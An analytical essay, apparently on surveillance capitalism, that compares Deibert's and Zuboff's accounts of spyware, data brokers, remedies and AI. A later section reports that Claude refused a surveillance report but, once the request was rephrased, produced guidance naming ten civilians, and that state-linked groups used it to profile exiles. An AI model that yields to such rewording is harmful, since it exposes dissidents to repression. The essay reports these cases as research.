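In his testimony, Deibert says that governments now combine spyware, which gives them access to a victim's phone, with orders to platforms and purchases from brokers, which reveal the victim's home, workplace, religion, friends and usual routes. They can use the resulting dossier to plan a harassment campaign or, at worst, a kidnapping or murder. He says the Citizen Lab has observed perpetrators combining tactics, but the case he describes in most detail, Khashoggi's, involves spyware and not advertising data. In a milder American example, the Department of Homeland Security used Tangles in 2020 to compile dossiers on Black Lives Matter protesters in Portland.

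### Which power to fear

In *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, Zuboff recalls that the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, recommended an online privacy law in 2000. After the attacks of September 2001, politicians lost interest in restricting companies whose data might help find terrorists. Intelligence agencies wanted Google's methods, and the company hoped to avoid regulation. She calls the result "surveillance exceptionalism".

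In Zuboff's history, the state lets the companies grow, and the danger she sees is what they then do to everyone. Deibert mostly follows the data from the companies back to the state. The two accounts fit together well, and he does not present his as a correction of hers.

Deibert and Zuboff differ on how power does harm. In Zuboff's account, those who hold instrumentarian power don't care what people believe. In Deibert's cases, Saudi intelligence cared very much what Abdulaziz and Khashoggi believed, and ICE wants to find where immigrants live rather than steer them towards a purchase. These cases show that records of people's lives are dangerous even without behavioural control, but they don't show that Zuboff is right about such control.

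The two concerns can diverge widely, as they did during the pandemic. In 2020 Apple and Google built a system that let phones warn people who had been near someone with Covid-19. They barred health authorities' apps from using it if the apps also collected location data, and some European governments objected. In her 2022 paper Zuboff treats this as two companies using their control of infrastructure to subdue elected governments. Someone with Deibert's worries would also notice that the companies had kept states from getting a large store of data on people's movements and contacts. Both readings are reasonable, since the rule was sensible but the people who made it were unelected.

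### Retreat, reform and restraint

In *Reset*, Deibert considers three responses: retreat, reform and restraint. Retreat means giving up the technology, which he rejects because most people need it and benefit from it. Reform means separate improvements, such as better moderation on Facebook, which he thinks are too small without a guiding principle. He proposes restraint as that principle.

Deibert takes it from republican political thought, a tradition much older than the American party. Republicans in this sense assume that people with unchecked power will eventually abuse it. In 1748 the French philosopher Montesquieu therefore argued for dividing power among a legislature, an executive and courts, so that each could obstruct the others. Deibert applies the same reasoning to companies. In Diamond's summary, citizens must restrain the government, which must in turn restrain the corporations.

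Deibert proposes laws that would limit which data companies may collect and how long they may keep it. Companies would have to encrypt and anonymize what they kept, and could share it with governments only under the oversight of independent bodies able to impose real punishments. Security agencies could use spyware only where it was necessary and proportionate, and would have to account for its use to legislators. Democracies would restrict spyware exports. Deibert also defends end-to-end encryption, which keeps messages unreadable to the company that carries them, and wants users to be able to move their data to another service and repair their own devices. In his 2026 testimony he asks Canada to add sanctions and visa bans against people who engineer spyware abuses, and to let victims sue. Such lawsuits can succeed. In January 2026 an English court ordered Saudi Arabia to pay more than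 £3 million to a dissident in London whose phones had been hacked with Pegasus.

Of these proposals, strict limits on collection would help the nurse most. End-to-end encryption would do nothing, because the nurse's location leaves the phone through the weather app, not in a message. Anonymizing the data would do little, because a record of nights at one address and days at one hospital is enough to identify the nurse without a name. But a stronger law will not achieve much if regulators don't enforce it. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation, which Deibert praises and wants to strengthen, is already fairly strict, yet the Citizen Lab reports that apps and websites still broadcast an average European's data a few hundred times a day.

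### Ending extraction

Zuboff thinks rules of this kind come too late. In her 2022 paper, she describes surveillance capitalism as developing in stages, each dependent on the one before. Companies first extract data in secret, which lets them concentrate knowledge. They then influence behaviour from a distance, and finally take over some of the work of governing. Regulators who address a late result, such as disinformation, leave its cause in place. She therefore wants democracies to abolish secret extraction itself and to create new rights and public institutions for the digital age. She writes that "It is not possible to have both" surveillance capitalism and democracy.

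This is hard to accept literally, because many countries have had both over the past twenty years. Zuboff means it as a forecast that one order will eventually absorb the other. The evidence on Webloc supports part of her worry, since elected governments have used the industry's data to avoid their own courts, but it doesn't show that one order must absorb the other.

Zuboff's remedy would work best against government purchases of data. If the weather app could use the nurse's location for the forecast but then had to discard it, the brokers would have nothing to sell. The remedy would not stop Pegasus, and a court could still demand whatever data a company needed to keep in order to provide its service. Deibert's programme covers those cases better. Zuboff's remedy also depends on defining surplus data by its use. Legislators would have to distinguish a bank that checks a customer's location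 to detect fraud from an advertiser that uses the same data.

### Whether restraint can work while the data is for sale

Diamond calls Deibert's programme "compelling, if still partial", and wants a fuller plan for challenging the largest companies' dominance. He grants that challenging it is awkward while those companies compete with Chinese state-backed firms. The objection applies less to the 2019 article, where Deibert called for strong antitrust laws.

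Breaking up the largest companies might not help much with advertising intelligence. Brokers and the makers of app software are numerous and often obscure, and several smaller advertising exchanges could leak as much data as one large one. A dominant company can also close a leak quickly. Apple made location data harder for brokers to get when it began requiring apps to ask before tracking people. But Google had listed Discover-Tech as an advertising vendor since 2020 and dropped it only in 2026. This suggests that dominant companies can restrain the market but have little reason to look hard for abuse unless someone makes them.

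In 2019, Deibert doubted that companies could stop the harm without giving up the business model behind it, and said that a handful of regulations would have negligible effects. The limits on data he proposes in *Reset* go further. If governments enforced them strictly, companies could still sell advertisements, for example by matching them to the page instead of the person, but much of what Zuboff calls surveillance capitalism would disappear. On data collection, Deibert's "restraint" is therefore closer to Zuboff's "abolition" than the two words suggest. Their programmes differ more if governments adopt only Deibert's limits on their own access to data and leave the commercial market alone.

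ICE's purchases show how weak those limits can be on their own. The agency had been buying phone location data since 2019. In 2023 an internal Homeland Security report found that ICE and other agencies had broken federal law by doing this, and ICE said it stopped using the data late that year. But brokers kept selling it, and in September 2025, under a new president, ICE bought Webloc licences. A law against collecting the data would have left ICE much less to buy. A later Congress could repeal such a law, though, so Zuboff's remedy would also need the divided power that Deibert takes from Montesquieu.

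## What each account implies for machine learning that depends on large amounts of data

Deibert and Zuboff wrote about machine learning before chatbots became popular. The software that estimated whether the runner would click on a shoe advertisement used machine learning, as does the software that ranks posts. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, public attention has moved to large language models, which learn from huge collections of text and can write, summarize and answer questions. These models don't use personal data in the way an advertising auction does, and people can do a lot of harm with them while using very little personal data, so it is less obvious that either account still applies.

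### What Deibert has said about AI

In *Reset*, Deibert presents AI as strengthening dangers he had already described. In Diamond's summary, social media companies use AI and their stores of data to keep adjusting the addiction loop to each user's preferences, biases and anxieties. The Chinese state combines cameras, facial recognition, censorship and biometric data, and invests enormous sums in AI to get more out of them. Both examples depend on records about particular people, so in 2020 Deibert's worry about AI was largely about data collection.

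By 2025 Deibert was saying more about what the software produces. In September he wrote an article for the *Globe and Mail* in reply to Evan Solomon, Canada's first minister of AI. The Citizen Lab's summary, *Canada's New Minister of AI Must Not Be Naive to Its Harms* (2025), says that AI's efficiency may be what makes it harmful, because psychological operations and cybercrimes no longer take much time or money. "Poorly regulated, ethically dubious startups now offer industrial-scale ideological manipulation as a service," he wrote. That sentence describes what the startups offer, so Doctorow's warning about sales pitches applies to them too. Cheap software makes manipulation easier to attempt, whether or not anyone believes the messages.

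In October Deibert told the *Financial Post* that the industry could experiment on human populations "largely unrestrained", according to the Citizen Lab's *Canada isn't doing its part to stop AI government surveillance* (2025). The word recalls the principle of restraint in *Reset*. That autumn the Canadian government held a thirty-day consultation on its AI strategy. Deibert did not take part, telling Lunau, "I don't want to lend credibility to such flawed processes by participating" (*Evan Solomon Wants Canada to Trust AI. Can We Trust Evan Solomon?*, 2026). He did sign an open letter criticising the government's survey for favouring business interests and its task force for lacking human rights groups. He wanted updated privacy legislation, independent audits of AI companies' platforms, and laws requiring the companies to be more transparent.

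Deibert's fullest statement is his testimony of March 2026, in which he gives three reasons to expect much more repression across borders: the authoritarian turn he sees in the United States, Canada's more pragmatic foreign policy, and AI. He says it is too early to know AI's overall effects, but he is "certain" that it will increase the scale, speed and precision of such repression. Anyone can use a free chatbot such as Grok to make a plausible video of a dissident doing something embarrassing, and spyware firms have started to advertise AI features. He asks Canada to regulate AI, especially public agencies' use of it, and to stop cooperating on AI with governments that persecute people abroad.

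Deibert also worries about government pressure on AI companies. When Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused some uses that the American government wanted, the government designated it a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. Whatever the courts decided, he predicted, people would remember the case for showing companies the consequences of refusing.

### An influence operation aimed at Iran

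One of Deibert's examples of AI misuse is an operation that he and his colleagues investigated and call PRISONBREAK. *We Say You Want a Revolution* (Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a network of more than 50 fake accounts on X that urged Iranians to overthrow their government.

Darren Linvill of Clemson University found the first 37 accounts. They posted at the same hours, used identical strings of hashtags, and had stolen or unidentifiable profile pictures. The operators had set up almost all the accounts in 2023, but 99.5 per cent of the posts came after January 2025. About half the accounts used the same obscure email domain. At least three-quarters of the posts came from X's desktop site during Middle Eastern working hours, whereas most ordinary users post from their phones at all hours.

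On 23 June 2025 Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. The strikes lasted from 11:17 to 12:18. At 12:05 one of the accounts posted an AI-generated video of an explosion at the prison entrance, and several international news outlets republished it as real. At 12:36 the network began telling people to go to the prison and free the inmates, and assured them the area was safe. One of these posts got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, but the others got almost no response. The network failed to bring a crowd to the prison.

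Fittarelli and colleagues think an Israeli agency or its contractor most likely ran the network. They rate American involvement as less likely and consider any other government unlikely. They do not claim proof, partly because X restricts outside researchers' access to the account data they would need.

They rely heavily on timing to infer that the operators prepared the video in advance and so knew about the strike. But the video appeared 48 minutes after the first explosion, and they concede that a professional team could conceivably have made it that quickly. As video generators get faster, timing will become weaker evidence of advance knowledge. AI's efficiency therefore helps people who run such operations and makes them harder to identify.

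The case supports what Deibert says about efficiency, but it shows little about personal data. The operators didn't need to know anything about individual Iranians. They posted into X's discussion groups, including one whose 17,600 members promise to follow each other, and may have paid for promotion. X's ranking system probably helped, since it favours sensational posts. AI wasn't always necessary either. Posts about nightly protests from balconies got 20,000 to 60,000 views each, and for some the operators just cropped other people's clips or put old sound over a new picture.

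### Training, inference and collection

Personal data can matter to machine learning in three ways. A company can train a model on it, someone with a model can infer new facts from data they already have, and a chatbot can collect information nobody had recorded before. Deibert does not separate these, and he supports his claims about some of them much better than others.

Deibert describes training only indirectly, through the software in *Reset* that tunes what each person sees and therefore has to learn from past behaviour. In his testimony, he attributes the progress of language models partly to a massive increase in computing power and does not discuss what they learned from. He also doesn't argue there that chatbots are built on surveillance, though his phrase "raw material" could suggest it.

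Deibert is much more definite about inference. Suppose a student criticized a government under a false name in 2014 and mentioned a home town, a football club and a sister's wedding in different posts. An analyst could have compared these details with profiles under real names, but it might have taken days for each person. Deibert cites research showing that language models can unmask social media users quickly and effectively. He points out that this endangers activists for things they wrote years ago, when a pseudonym was reasonable protection. New limits on collecting data would not help the student, because the posts are already public.

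Deibert says that AI platforms gather "voluminous amounts of highly personalized information" about their users. He asks how far they may be complying with secret government orders to hand it over, but gives no example of such an order. Still, the concern follows from his account of compelled disclosure, and chatbots make it more serious. The runner who searched for "sore knee after runing" told Google only about a knee. Someone talking to a chatbot might add that the pain began after they lost a job, that they are sleeping badly, and that they have not told their family.

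### What governments have done with Claude

Better evidence on inference appeared in September 2026, when Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described state-linked groups that had used Claude for surveillance. Citizen Lab researchers Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) analysed these cases in *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*. Their argument is close to Deibert's, though he is not a co-author. The anoni.net community summarizes both documents in *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) and, in Chinese, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026).

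Pundyk and colleagues argue that repression abroad used to require linguists, trained analysts and software engineers, and that AI can now do part of their work. Exiles leave traces on social media, in messaging apps, in public databases and on their organizations' websites. A model can combine these into a report on a person's contacts, probable politics, location and weaknesses. One group had automated the review of at least 15 to 30 foreign news reports a day. TNW's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a Chinese case in which the operators had Claude rate how politically sensitive people's posts were and pick out individuals for what they called "control".

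Anthropic's safeguards worked unevenly. In one case, Claude refused to write a surveillance report, but after the user rephrased the request, it produced guidance that named ten civilians. In another case, a group used Claude to build a monitoring system that ran entirely on models on the group's own computers. Anthropic closed the account but could not switch off the system.

These cases support Deibert's prediction about speed and scale but offer less evidence about precision. The researchers note that Anthropic did not show that the surveillance led to any physical attack. The cases also include only what one company detected over a few months. Jacob Klein, who leads threat intelligence at Anthropic, said that AI was making state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target. Their targets may still change, since a government that once ignored minor critics to save its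 analysts' time would have less reason to do so.

Much of the information in these reports came from public sources, so a ban on commercial data collection would have removed only part of it. Pundyk and colleagues instead want AI companies to look for suspicious combinations of tasks, such as monitoring someone's posts, locating them and inferring their politics. They also want companies to warn the communities under attack and preserve evidence.

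This creates a difficulty for Deibert, because Anthropic could investigate these groups using its records of what they did with Claude, and access to such records also makes AI companies attractive to governments seeking data on their users. In his testimony, Deibert praises such disclosures and, in the same sentence, raises the possibility of secret orders. Independent audits could check how a company uses its access, but they wouldn't remove the records.

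### Zuboff's claim that AI continues surveillance capitalism

Zuboff connects AI to the data business much more directly than Deibert does. In December 2025 the Spanish newspaper *El País* published an interview with her headlined "AI is surveillance capitalism continuing to evolve and expand".

This has a lot in its favour as history. Advertising profits paid for much of the research at Google and Facebook, and in 2017 Google researchers published the design that most language models still use. It is less accurate about what the models learn from. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) reports that about 60 per cent of the training mixture for OpenAI's GPT-3 was filtered text from a general crawl of the web. Another 22 per cent came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the rest was books and Wikipedia. Most of this was writing that people had published, not records of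 their clicks and movements. Reddit votes were a small exception, because OpenAI used them to choose which linked pages to include.

Companies have since become more secretive about their training data, so it is hard to say how much behavioural data they now use, but they do use some. OpenAI trains on ordinary users' conversations unless they opt out, and in 2025 Anthropic began asking its consumer users for permission to do the same. Meta trains on public Facebook and Instagram posts.

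Zuboff's complaint that companies take what they want without asking applies fairly well to the use of published writing as training data, but her concept of behavioural surplus applies poorly. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and nobody buys that prediction as a forecast of what the writer will do. A model trained on old running magazines can learn how to explain a knee injury without learning anything about a particular runner.

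The way AI companies earn money also raises a problem for Zuboff's theory. OpenAI and Anthropic have made most of their revenue from subscriptions and from businesses that pay to use their models. In Zuboff's theory, companies use data from their users to sell predictions to other customers, but a chatbot's subscribers are themselves the customers. A subscription does not by itself protect their privacy, but it does not involve the sale of predictions on which her theory depends.

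Advertising is now entering this market too. OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026, and the AI passage of Deibert's testimony links to a *New York Times* opinion piece on the subject. In many countries, Meta has used people's conversations with its AI since December 2025 to choose the posts and advertisements they see. It has also introduced Muse, an assistant that runs around the clock, and Just Security's *AI & Emerging Technology* page warns of significant implications for users' autonomy and privacy. If the runner tells Meta's assistant about the knee and then sees an advertisement for cushioned shoes, Zuboff's original account applies almost unchanged.

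Zuboff's claim is therefore true of Meta, is becoming more plausible for OpenAI, and poorly describes a subscription service that does not use conversations for advertising. Her history of Google suggests that such a service may not stay that way, since Google too left its records largely unsold until investors wanted more revenue. AI companies spend far more than Google did in 2001, and they can draw on conversations rather than search terms.

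In *They steal our data, they steal our democracy*, Zuboff (2026) still argues that societies must abolish business practices that do unacceptable harm to people, as they did with child labour and slavery. Abolition could stop Meta from using conversations for advertising, but it would do little about PRISONBREAK or a government that runs its own model on public posts. Deibert's proposals address those dangers more directly, though Canadian audits cannot cover a foreign intelligence service's computers either.

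### Energy, water and mining

Deibert's fourth painful truth is that digital communication damages the environment. In Diamond's summary of *Reset*, electronics need scores of metals and nearly all the rare-earth elements, most of which are expensive and polluting to mine. Factories produce toxic waste, and companies design devices to be replaced early. Storing and moving data takes electricity, much of it from fossil fuels, and server farms need large amounts of water for cooling. Deibert cites one estimate that global communications use seven per cent of the world's electricity, and that this share could triple in ten years.

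That estimate covers much more than data centres. In *Energy and AI* (2025), the International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, and expected their consumption to more than double by 2030, mainly because of AI. Deibert's seven per cent should therefore probably not be read as a figure for "the cloud", though the agency's forecast supports his view that demand is growing quickly.

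Deibert appears not to have applied this argument to AI data centres. His 2026 testimony does not mention electricity or water, and in Lunau's article Matt Hatfield of the campaign group OpenMedia, not Deibert, raises AI's use of both. The argument extends easily to AI data centres because they also need metals, power and cooling. But *Reset* connects the damage to ever-growing volumes of data, while much of AI's demand comes from the amount of calculation. A model uses as much electricity to answer a question for a paying subscriber as for a free user who is then shown an advertisement. Ending surveillance capitalism would not remove that electricity use. The problem therefore belongs more to Deibert's study of the whole communications ecosystem than to Zuboff's theory of one business model.
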